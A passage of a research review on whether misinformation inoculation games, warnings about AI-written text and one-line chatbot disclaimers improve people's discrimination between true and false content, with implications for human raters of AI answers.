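People who played Bad News became more conservative in their judgements in every experiment. The change was significant for all headlines except set B, in which true and false headlines were easier to tell apart from the start. This suggests that the game makes people stricter mainly when they are unsure. Raters are often unsure, so they would probably react more like the people who saw set A.

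The evidence on discrimination is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Only the 2019 survey's gain in the table is statistically significant, and the paper's Bayesian tests mostly favoured no effect. But in all three experiments with a Tetris group, the area changed by 0.01 to 0.03 more after Bad News than after Tetris. With 50 to 100 people in each group, a real gain of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance.

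In one experiment on Go Viral!, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among people who played the game, but it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 among people who played Tetris. Tetris teaches nothing about news, so something about the test itself must have caused at least part of the rise. Studies without a comparison group, including the large 2019 survey, cannot rule out a false gain of this kind.

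Researchers outside both groups have found a similar pattern. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) tested 353 Canadian undergraduates and found that the game made them rate posts more conservatively but had little if any effect on discrimination. Graham and colleagues point out that players may have found the posts less believable, or may only have started using lower numbers on the scale. Either change could lower the scores that raters give.

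### A large gain in India and an attempt to repeat it

The largest improvement in discrimination comes from India, where Iyengar and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 adults recruited through universities. The Southampton reanalysis of their data found d = 0.45 for discrimination and only 0.15 for response bias. Unlike in the 2019 survey, ratings of the true headlines had room to rise. However, everyone rated the same set of eight headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards. If the second set was easier, scores would have risen even without the game.

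Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, used the same headlines with 150 people of Indian nationality. They counterbalanced the two sets, showing them to about half the participants in the original order and to the rest in reverse. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and B″D went from 0.05 to 0.09. Neither change was significant.

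This result casts doubt on the Indian finding but doesn't show what caused that finding. If the second set of headlines had been easier, people who saw the headlines in the original order should have improved again, but they didn't. The headlines were also older by then, and the new participants came from an online research platform rather than from universities. Seabrooke and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.30. They found a very small loss (−0.04), with a rough 95 percent interval, calculated here, of −0.20 to 0.12. That interval excludes a gain as large as the original one, but not a small gain. Each person's score was also very imprecise because each test had only two true and six false headlines.

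Seabrooke and colleagues also discuss a Swedish study in which 516 school students improved from 0.87 to 0.91. They call this effect negligible (d = 0.06). That figure looks too low, since a smaller rise in the 2019 survey gave d = 0.17. But the Swedish study had no comparison group, so the gain may not have come from the game.

They suggest several reasons why the game might not help. It spends little time on what true news looks like. People already judge headlines fairly well by intuition, so a list of explicit rules may add little. And the techniques it teaches are not unique to false news, since reputable newspapers also covered COVID-19 in a highly polarised way. Raters would face this last problem too, since right answers can also be confident, fluent and full of citations.

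### Adding feedback

Bad News shows players how misinformation works but was not designed to correct their judgements of real headlines. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, tested whether such corrections help, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2024).

In their first experiment, 191 people rated 12 headlines, played Bad News and then rated 12 new ones. A random half also had to name the technique used in each new headline, and then received feedback on whether it was real, which technique it used and whether their rating was right. A week later, everyone rated the original 12 again without feedback. Compared with people who had only played the game, those who had received feedback rated false headlines 0.56 standard deviations lower and true ones 1.03 higher, whereas suspicion alone would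 have lowered both ratings.

Some of this effect may have come from how people used the scale. Participants received praise only for extreme ratings, such as 1 or 2 for a false headline, and using the extremes more often can widen the average gap without improving discrimination. Leder and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of feedback in a second experiment, which 312 British residents completed. The table shows how each group's ratings changed over the week, compared with those of people who only played the game.

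| Feedback after the game | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rating was right or wrong | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| The same, with the ideal extreme rating | −0.71 | +0.74 |
| The same as the first, with practice in naming techniques | −0.21 (could be chance) | +0.41 |

Showing people the ideal extreme rating produced the largest changes, which fits the concern about scale use. But simple feedback also moved ratings of both true and false headlines in the right direction, even though it counted any rating on the correct side of the midpoint as right. Practice in naming manipulation techniques did not add to this improvement and may have weakened the effect on false headlines. A developer might therefore prepare raters better by correcting their judgements than by having them memorise a list of techniques.

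The team then added a short exercise with four or five headlines to the public versions of Bad News and Harmony Square, a similar game. When players called a real headline misleading, the game warned them against being too sceptical. The researchers could not assign players at random, so they compared people who had played at different times. Without the exercise, players of both games trusted real news less afterwards, which was the side effect the team's critics had described. With the exercise, players distinguished true from false news better, mainly because they recognised more of the real news as real.

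Seabrooke and colleagues list ROC results for three of these public tests. In the largest, with about 2,500 players, the game alone made people more conservative (d = 0.35) and did not significantly change discrimination (−0.05). With the exercise, the shift in bias was smaller (0.16) and discrimination improved very slightly (0.06). Discrimination also improved in the other two tests, both with the exercise, by 0.06 and 0.19. Seabrooke and colleagues consider these gains negligible, but they leave out the two randomised experiments, where feedback had clearer effects on the ratings. The drop in undue scepticism may matter more in practice than the gains in discrimination.

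But practice with corrections does not always work. In an earlier experiment with 282 Americans, the Southampton group compared Bad News, no training, and two versions of a task in which people learned from examples of true and false news. Discrimination did not differ significantly between the conditions.

### Two syntheses that disagree

In October 2025 the Cambridge side answered its critics with a much larger dataset. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), including van der Linden, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effect in each experiment and the overall effect together. Both games and videos improved discrimination without making participants generally more sceptical or more credulous. The abstract does not give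 the size of the improvement. Simchon and colleagues conclude that the method is ready for large-scale use.

A preprint from May 2025 had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2025) combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants in a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once through the control groups they share. It covered inoculation and other methods, such as media literacy training and payments for accuracy. Inoculation did not improve discrimination, and it made people stricter.

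The main results are below, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. A positive change in criterion means people accepted fewer headlines of both kinds.

| Treatment | People treated | Change in d′ | Change in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy training | 5,015 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Prompts to think about accuracy | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
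| Feedback | 57 | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.51) | 0.21 (−0.09 to 0.53) |
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |

The two syntheses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sun's total of 30,530 comes from an extended dataset that includes ratings from before the treatment and from weeks after it. Sun's main analysis used 19,260 people, only 729 of whom had received inoculation. Its interval for d′ for inoculation extends to 0.14, so the result is compatible with a small improvement that Simchon's larger collection of inoculation experiments could detect. The syntheses disagree more sharply about response bias, but the lower end of Sun's interval for inoculation is only just above zero.

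The way Sun and colleagues handled ratings may also have influenced their result. They turned every rating scale into a choice between accepting and rejecting, treated answers at the midpoint as missing, and excluded participants with missing values. Overall, they lost about 28 percent of participants. Experiments on Bad News normally use a seven-point scale, which has a midpoint, so the exclusions may have removed many people who were unsure about a headline. In the Southampton reanalysis, the game had the clearest effect on headlines that people were unsure about.

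Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments in Simchon's synthesis came from the same extended research group. Combining them cannot remove any flaw they share. Stafford's example of such a flaw is the use of false news with clear but unrealistic signs of being false. In Basol's 2020 experiment, the researchers wrote three false headlines for each technique the game teaches. Players who learn to recognise the techniques could do better on such headlines and still miss false stories that don't use them. For the same reason, a test of prebunking for raters should include wrong answers with errors that the training did not cover.

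After reading Simchon's results, Stafford moved somewhat towards believing that inoculation works but still saw room for doubt, partly because of a study by Hoes and colleagues (2024). They collected their own data and, according to Stafford, found that people became more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. The study's title refers to prominent misinformation interventions in general, so the study is weaker evidence about Bad News than about the wider risk of causing distrust.

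Differences between types of inoculation may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because Simchon and colleagues found improvements with both games and videos. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, combined 42 studies of games and other formats and also found better discernment, but only 12 of the studies reported it for credibility ratings. Seabrooke and colleagues add that inoculation mostly lowered the credibility of real news in the studies that both Lu's team and the Southampton group analysed.

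Some inoculations may also have narrow benefits. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* describes one focused on accuracy that made people slightly better, by 0.11 standard deviations, at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action. Their judgements of true statements, and of false statements supporting climate action, did not change meaningfully. This pattern is consistent with a specific improvement without general distrust, though it came from an exploratory analysis.

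These results suggest that Bad News on its own improves discrimination slightly at best. It often also makes people stricter, especially about headlines they find hard to judge. The critics have not shown that the improvement is zero, and Simchon's finding of no added bias is hard to reconcile with the shifts in the individual experiments. Seabrooke's paper appeared two months after Simchon's and does not discuss it.

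A third team, independent of both groups, is working on another synthesis. Its research plan, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), was registered before data collection. The team plans to calculate changes in d′ and c for each experiment and then combine them. It will drop ratings at the midpoint of a scale, so its synthesis may not show whether dropping them affects the results. In June 2025, Pfänder and Altay presented the team's progress in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025). They had data from 13 experiments, none of them on inoculation, and considered it unclear whether interventions against misinformation improve discrimination or only increase scepticism. The team does not appear to have published final results.

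Pfänder and Altay also summarise their earlier review of 67 papers on how people judge news. In 298 of 303 comparisons, people rated true news as more accurate than false news. In 203 comparisons, they made more errors on true news than on false news. Making people more sceptical is a poor way to help those who already doubt too much. Raters may instead be too trusting, since those in Wen's experiment approved around half or more of the trained models' wrong answers.

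### Paying people to be right

Financial incentives were the only treatment in Sun's main analysis that clearly improved discrimination, and they did so without making people stricter. The effect is modest. To illustrate its size, the next table applies Sun's estimated changes to the first section's invented group of unwarned raters, who saw 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
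|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 85 | 55 |
| Inoculation | 82 | 51 |
| Financial incentives | 88 | 52 |

Inoculation prevents raters from approving four wrong answers, and incentives prevent three such approvals. But inoculation also leads raters to reject three more right answers, while incentives lead them to approve three more. A developer who counted only approved wrong answers would slightly prefer inoculation. These estimates come from news headlines, and the effects on AI answers could be larger or smaller.

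One plausible reason for the effect is that people know more than they usually bother to use, and take more care when accuracy is rewarded. The improvement was smaller among people over 50 than among those aged 18 to 29. Incentives would probably help less where raters are already trying hard. Wen's raters already earned more for correct judgements, but they still accepted many wrong answers.

Developers can pay raters for correct judgements only on questions whose answers they know. On other questions, they could pay raters for agreeing with one another, but that would also reward mistakes that most raters share.

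## Warning readers that AI text can mislead

Raters know that an AI system wrote the texts they judge, and most of these texts are longer than the headlines in the Bad News experiments. A few researchers have warned people about AI-written material in particular. In the most detailed study, a warning lowered readers' trust in AI but did little to stop a misleading article from persuading them. In experiments that also included true material, warnings lowered belief in the true material as well.

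### Less trust, but almost as much persuasion

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments with 1,223 American adults in total. In the first, participates read a 529-word article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for a one-sided case and edited the result, as someone spreading propaganda might. They chose the topic because most people have heard of it but know few details and have no firm opinion. A control group read about a retiring radio host instead.

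One group saw a human name above the misleading article. The others saw that ChatGPT had written it, and three of these groups also received a message:

- The trust boost, shown before the article, described how much data AI systems can draw on and what safeguards companies have added.
- The inoculation, also shown before the article, explained that AI systems can repeat human biases and cannot tell accurate information from inaccurate information.
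- The disclaimer, shown after the article, was ChatGPT's own: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

Spearing and colleagues call their inoculation "source-focused" because it discredits AI as a source without addressing the argument itself. Participants read general reasons to doubt AI text, not refutations like those McGuire's students read, so the treatment was closer to a detailed warning than to prebunking.

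After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and then their trust in AI-generated information. The inoculation lowered trust by about 0.43 standard deviations. It lowered agreement with the article's position by only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer and the trust boost had no significant effect on either measure.

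The second experiment used a stronger article and a stronger warning. ChatGPT wrote 20 misleading claims with invented evidence, and the researchers built the article around the seven that a separate group found most persuasive. One claim was that tax incentives had raised innovation and patent filings by 30 percent, which it attributed to a nonexistent professor speaking at a nonexistent conference. Just before the article, participants read a new inoculation that described this tactic, explaining that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and studies and attach them to real or fake experts.

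Some participants also received a 77-word debunking after the article. It told them that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that the evidence was largely incorrect. It also listed the main criticisms of the policy, including that it mostly benefits the wealthy and creates few jobs.

The table shows how much more each group agreed with the article's position than the control group did. The figures are in standard deviations, calculated here from the published test results assuming equal group sizes.

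| Shown with the AI-written article | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Disclaimer | 0.58 | – |
| Inoculation | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Debunking | – | 0.48 |
| Inoculation and debunking | – | 0.20 (could be chance) |

In the second experiment, the inoculation reduced the article's influence by 0.25 standard deviations and the debunking reduced it by 0.36. Only the debunking's effect was statistically significant, but the two effects did not differ significantly. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a real effect of 0.25. The inoculation's average effect across the two experiments was about 0.16, with a rough 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The inoculation may therefore have helped a little, but most of the article's influence remained.

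People who received both the inoculation and the debunking did not differ significantly from the control group. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but the evidence for complete elimination is weak because the interval around the remaining difference of 0.20 runs from about −0.07 to 0.48.

Developers could not use this combination on ordinary rating work, because to write a debunking they would already have to know which claims in an answer are false, and finding that out is the rater's job. They could add corrections to practice answers, as Leder and colleagues did with headlines.

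### How people can distrust a source and still believe it

A warning can lower a reader's general trust in AI text without making them doubt a particular claim. Suppose a reader expects AI text to be right 80 percent of the time and lowers this to 70 percent after a warning. The reader trusts AI less but still expects any given claim to be right, unless something about it looks wrong.

Spearing and colleagues think their participants may not have known enough economics to see what was wrong with the article. If so, the warning made them suspicious but gave them no way to rebut the argument. This would also explain why the inoculation seemed to help when a debunking followed it. People who received both agreed with the article 0.28 standard deviations less than those who received only the debunking, a difference that was barely significant. They learned from the debunking what was wrong with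 the article, and their distrust of AI may have made them more willing to accept the correction.

On this account, discrediting a source should mainly help people with moderate knowledge of a topic. People who know nothing about it cannot find the flaws even when they are suspicious, and experts may reject the argument even without a warning. Neither experiment tested this prediction. If it is right, a general warning would help least when raters judge answers far outside their field, unless they have the time and means to check the answers.

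Participants may also have assumed they would notice any false information, and so seen no need to apply the warning. Johnson and Madsen's survey found similar overconfidence. Or the article may have persuaded people because it was easy to read or matched what they already believed.

The author's identity also mattered little to begin with. People agreed with the article about as much when it carried the name "Alex Kennedy" as when it carried ChatGPT's. If readers pay little attention to who wrote an argument, lowering their opinion of the author cannot change much. Spearing and colleagues cite other studies in which people believed headlines less when a label said AI had written them, whether or not the headlines were true. A headline contains few reasons, so readers rely more on what they think of the source, whereas an article or a long chatbot answer gives reasons that can seem convincing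 whoever wrote them.

### Adding an activity to the warning

Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning might work better if people also experienced AI mistakes themselves. A preprint, *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, reports a related experiment with 400 participants. Some read a misleading AI-written article about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen, and others read a neutral article. Before the misleading article, one group read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, another received the explanation and an educational activity, and a third received neither.

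Both versions reduced trust in AI-generated information and weakened the article's influence on beliefs about sunscreen. The active version had larger effects, but neither removed the influence completely.

The two studies may disagree very little, although the success of the passive version seems to contradict Spearing's results. Spearing's second inoculation came close to statistical significance, and a small real effect could be significant in one experiment but not in another. The preprint's abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how far apart the results are.

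The topics may also have made a difference. Tax cuts for high earners are a political issue, so people may judge an argument about them by their politics. Few people have an opinion on nanoparticles in sunscreen, so a warning may have influenced them more easily. This explanation fits poorly with the idea that warnings fail when readers lack knowledge, because most people probably know even less about nanoparticles than about taxes. Either the participants in the sunscreen experiment found some other reason to doubt the article, or distrust of its source was enough by itself.

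Neither study shows whether people became better at telling accurate text from misleading text. Spearing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine how the inoculation affects responses to accurate AI text. According to its abstract, the sunscreen experiment compared a misleading article only with a neutral one. The active version may have worked better because it taught people something useful, or only because it made them more suspicious.

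### What happens to belief in true material

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) did include true items. In November 2023, they randomly divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video showing how to use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about using the same tools to make art (a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes). The third group watched nothing. Neither video gave advice on how to recognise AI-generated material.

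Everyone then saw eight news items, each with a headline and an image, and said whether the event had really happened. Four items were genuine, and the researchers had made the other four with AI. Discrimination between genuine and AI-made items (d′) was 0.12 in the group without a video and 0.14 in the group that watched the video about fake news, so the video made no noticeable difference.

The video seemed to make people more suspicious. Viewers had 16 percent higher odds of calling an item fake than people who watched nothing, which amounts to about four more items in every hundred. The effect did not differ significantly between genuine and false items. Many viewers wrote afterwards that the video had scared them or that they no longer knew what to believe.

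The evidence for this shift is not strong. Response bias (c) was 0.07 without a video and 0.22 after the fake news video, but the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant when Tulin and colleagues calculated one score per person. The significant result came from an analysis that treated the roughly 7,000 ratings as separate observations, which may overstate its certainty because each person gave eight ratings. People who watched the art video fell between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so merely learning what AI can do may cause some of the doubt.

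The items were also extremely hard. The average d′ for the whole sample was 0.15, barely better than guessing, so the experiment could hardly have shown a loss of discrimination. It could have shown a gain, but the video taught nothing that would have helped people tell the items apart. Raters who can't tell whether an answer is right just by reading it are in a similar position, and a warning without a method of checking would probably affect only how often they judge an answer to be right.

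An older experiment found the same problem with a warning that did contain advice. In May 2017, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021, *Real Solutions for Fake News?*) showed American internet users six false political headlines and three true ones. Some participants first saw a message with tips for spotting false news, modelled on one that Facebook had placed at the top of its users' feeds. On a four-point scale, the message lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.08 and of true ones by 0.12, two small effects that did not differ significantly from each other. The true headlines were rated less accurate even though they included two major news stories from the previous month, Neil Gorsuch's confirmation to the Supreme Court and American air strikes in Syria.

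Clayton and colleagues also tested labels on particular headlines. Without a general warning, 29 percent of participants accepted false headlines that had no label. The share fell to 19 percent with a label saying that fact-checkers disputed the headline, and to 16 percent with one saying that fact-checkers had rated it false. These labels did not measurably reduce belief in true headlines. As with debunking, though, someone has to know which items are false before labelling them.

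The general warning also did less harm when people saw such labels. Among participants who saw "Rated false" labels on four of the six false headlines, it changed belief in true headlines by only about +0.02, instead of −0.12. This was one of several comparisons in the study, so it may be a chance result. Or people may be less likely to doubt everything else when they have something specific to suspect. A developer could test this by giving raters a general warning either alone or with a few marked examples of wrong answers.

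Warnings about deepfakes, realistic computer-generated videos of people saying things they never said, have produced larger effects. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, filmed an actor giving a speech as a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and made a deepfake of the same speech. About 1,400 Americans watched one of the two videos, and half saw a warning above it that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

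Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised this rating by 0.50 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between these effects was not significant, but a useful warning would have raised the rating more for the deepfake. Since the actor and the words were the same, participants could have told the videos apart only by small visual flaws, and the warning did not describe these flaws.

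In a second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a real video from 2002 in which Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who agreed that the video was fake from 24 percent to 35 percent, and lowered the share who said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points. It therefore led some participants to reject accurate evidence they had just watched.

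This effect on a specific belief contrasts with Spearing's results. The deepfake warning appeared directly above the video and offered a complete explanation for anything surprising in it, which was that the whole video was fake. Romney's statement was surprising for a Republican, so that explanation was easy to accept. Spearing's readers could not dismiss the article so easily, because they knew that AI text is sometimes wrong but not which arguments to reject. If this explains the difference, a warning might do the most harm when a correct answer surprises the rater, for example by contradicting a common belief, and might do little about wrong answers that sound plausible.

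Ternovski and colleagues caution that their warning copied the alarmist tone of press coverage and that other kinds of information may work better. They cite research in which training made people somewhat better at telling deepfakes from real videos. In an article for The Conway Daily Sun, one researcher reports that both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting political deepfakes. As with the Instagram video, however, spotting more fakes doesn't by itself show that people got better at telling fake videos from real ones.

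### The case for preventive information

The International Panel on the Information Environment's 2026 review of randomised experiments, *Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI*, gives the most favourable assessment of such warnings. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the review covered 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, and preventive information was the countermeasure that worked most consistently.

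Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), two of the panel's scientists, explain in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that preventive information includes short explanations of how AI systems generate content, reminders that they make errors, and prompts to think about accuracy. This information reduced the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Labels on AI-generated content had much less consistent effects, and a badly designed label could backfire.

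The review also gives a reason to concentrate on text. According to Valenzuela and Herasimenka, people have become more sceptical of AI-generated images but now often find false AI-generated text more believable than true information. Most of the experiments used fixed passages. Chatbots that hold a conversation seem more persuasive, so the danger may be greater than the review's estimates.

The results of the review and Spearing's study are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. The reduction of 0.25 in Spearing's second experiment falls within the review's range, although it was not statistically significant by itself. Combining many experiments can detect effects that a single one would often miss. Valenzuela and Herasimenka call the effects small to moderate, and argue that they matter because platforms have hundreds of millions of users. Spearing and colleagues asked whether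 a warning protects a reader against one particular article, and an effect of this size leaves that reader mostly unprotected.

However, the reported reductions concern only misinformation. Neither Valenzuela and Herasimenka's article nor the Social Science Research Council's summary reports what happened to belief in accurate content. Experiments by Tulin, Clayton and Ternovski, and the study by Hoes and colleagues, suggest that it may fall too.

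Without a warning, the first section's invented raters approved 85 of 100 right answers and 55 of 100 wrong ones. If a warning made wrong answers seem less credible by 0.3 standard deviations, which is near the middle of the review's range, raters would approve about 43 of them. If right answers kept their credibility, raters would still approve 85 of them, and d′ would rise from 0.91 to 1.21. If right answers lost as much credibility as wrong ones, raters would approve only about 77 of them, and d′ would not change.

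## One-line disclaimers beside AI advice

ChatGPT and similar chatbots permanently display a one-line disclaimer that they can make mistakes, and a developer could add one to a rating screen at almost no cost. In Spearing's first experiment, this disclaimer did not measurably reduce the influence of a misleading article, but no participants read an accurate one. Few researchers have tested disclaimers beside both right and wrong advice, and their results range from no effect to a large but uncertain gain on one kind of task.

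### Logic questions and jars of beans

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 online workers four problems. Two were hard multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which require careful reasoning but no legal knowledge. For the other two, participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. They first answered each problem alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Correct answers earned a small bonus both times. On the LSAT questions, the advice was right about half the time.

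One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw a disclaimer after it, saying that they should verify the information and adapt it to their problem because the AI might not know the full context. The researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so participants could verify the advice only by thinking it through again.

Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, since nobody can tell whether someone who already agreed was relying on it. They calculated three measures:

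- Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is the share of right advice that people followed.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of wrong advice that people did not follow.
- The appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) is RLR / (1 − RSR).

If following advice counts as accepting it, RLR is the hit rate H and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate F, so the ratio is H / F. A ratio of 1 means people followed wrong advice as often as right advice.

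On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer raised the share of right advice that people followed from 0.66 to 0.71 (p = .2) and the share of wrong advice that they resisted from 0.44 to 0.56 (p = .05). The ratio of the share of right advice followed to the share of wrong advice followed rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the disclaimer had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05.

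The ratio can also rise when people merely become stricter. In the first section's invented example, warning A raises the ratio from 1.55 (85/55) to 2.00 (70/35) without changing discrimination. The next table therefore adds discrimination (d′) and response bias (c), calculated here from the published rates, and includes the study's two other treatments. One highlighted the words that GPT-4o had generated with the least confidence, and the other removed the final answer from the advice so that people had to work it out.

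| Shown to participants | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Advice with disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Advice without its final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The disclaimer seems to have improved discrimination with almost no change in response bias, which is what a developer would want from a warning. Highlighting mostly changed response bias. People resisted wrong advice more often, a significant change, but they also seemed to follow right advice less often (p = .1). The highlighting marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and a correct answer can contain such words simply because it could have been phrased in other ways. People who treated every red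 word as a sign of error would have rejected good advice along with bad.

The disclaimer's advantage may still be due to chance. About 100 people in each group answered two LSAT questions each. If each group gave about 170 usable answers, half of them in response to correct advice, the 95 percent interval for the 0.44 gain in d′ runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.0. The published p-values also appear to come from one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily because they count differences in only one direction.

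Bo and colleagues compared each of three treatments with the first group on four ratios, one from the LSAT questions and three from versions of the estimation measure. Of these twelve comparisons, only the disclaimer's effect on the LSAT questions was significant. If none of the treatments had worked, twelve independent tests would still have produced at least one significant result 46 percent of the time. The real figure is lower because the tests overlap, but one significant result in twelve is weak evidence. And with only two questions, the result could depend on how obvious the flaw was in one piece of wrong advice.

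The estimation task offers little support. People can move part of the way towards a suggested number, so the researchers used the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The researchers then used three different cut-offs for this weight to decide who had followed the advice. Advice counted as right if following it would have improved the person's first estimate. Each cell of the next table gives the figure for advice alone, then the figure for advice with the disclaimer. The d′ values were again calculated for this report.

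| What counted as following | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any move towards the advice | 91%, 91% | 85%, 78% | 1.07, 1.17 | 0.30, 0.57 |
| Moving more than halfway | 80%, 74% | 61%, 53% | 1.32, 1.38 | 0.56, 0.57 |
| Moving almost all the way | 47%, 39% | 32%, 21% | 1.45, 1.91 | 0.39, 0.53 |

None of the increases in the ratio was significant. At the middle cut-off, the disclaimer only made people stricter. At the highest cut-off, it significantly reduced how much of the wrong advice people adopted, but they also adopted less of the right advice. People who doubted the suggested number of beans had no good way to check it because many of the beans were hidden, whereas an LSAT question contains everything needed to find the mistake.

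The disclaimer also had a useful effect on confidence. Across all groups, people gained more confidence on the LSAT questions after making the wrong decision about the advice than after making the right one. The disclaimer group was the only one in which people who followed wrong advice gained significantly less confidence than those who followed right advice. With the disclaimer, people spent about as long on the advice as without it, whereas removing the final answer nearly doubled the relative time they spent on the estimates.

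Raters usually see an AI answer before forming their own, whereas participants in this study answered first, which Bo and colleagues note may itself make people think harder. The analysis also excludes participants who had independently made the same mistake as the AI. Raters who make the same mistake are especially likely to approve a wrong answer, and it is unclear from these results whether a disclaimer would help them.

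### Medical students and a second diagnosis

A trial of ChatGPT's own disclaimer found no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 fourth-year medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three written cases. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that always argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half saw the same disclaimer as Spearing's readers, displayed prominently. All the students could then change their answers.

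Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3 percent of cases without the warning and 15.9 percent with it. In their 2026 review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin cite this result as one reason they call the evidence on general warnings weak and mixed.

The trial could not measure whether the warning helped students tell right advice from wrong, because the researchers had deliberately written each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched was no more right or wrong than one who didn't. It tested only whether the warning made students less willing to take advice, and they were taking very little of it to begin with. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that another warning could hardly reduce it further.

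They support this explanation with the weight of advice, which was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier research. But with only two diagnoses available, a student had to switch completely or not at all, so 0.15 repeats the finding that about 15 percent switched. The students also may not have distrusted ChatGPT much, because when a case fits two diagnoses equally well, an argument from any source for the other one is a poor reason to change.

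The result is also less precise than the title suggests. The 95 percent interval for the odds of switching with the warning runs from 0.46 to 2.59 times the odds without it. Given a switching rate of 15.3 percent without the warning, the rate with it could be roughly 8 to 32 percent. The trial therefore can't rule out that the warning halved or doubled the number of switches.

Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60 percent of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 percent of those who hadn't (p = .059). If that difference is real, the warning led some students to engage more with the advice even though it didn't change their decisions. This could matter where developers ask raters to justify their scores.

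### Why the two experiments can differ

Without a disclaimer, reliance on the advice differed widely between experiments. Bo's participants followed 56 percent of the wrong LSAT advice, while Kıyak's students followed about 15 percent of all advice. A small shift in response bias that would lower acceptance from Bo's 56 percent to 48 percent would lower it from Kıyak's 15 percent to only 11 percent. Wen's raters were closer to Bo's participants in how much they relied on the advice.

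The participants also differed in what they could learn from rereading. Someone who rereads an LSAT question after a disclaimer may notice that the advice misrepresents the argument, but a case written to support two diagnoses will still support both on a second reading.

Knowledge probably matters too, although it could make a warning either more or less effective. The medical students had years of training in the subject and had already committed to an answer. Bo's participants got only 36 percent of the LSAT questions right on their own, when guessing would have given 20 percent, so they had more reason to want help. But people who know little may also be unable to use a warning. Jones and colleagues found that AI assistants arguing for the truth were more persuasive than those arguing for falsehoods, but only in conversations and only when people already felt confident in the true answer.

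Chance could account for the rest. Both studies are imprecise enough that a disclaimer with a small benefit could have produced either result.

### A warning beside right and wrong answers

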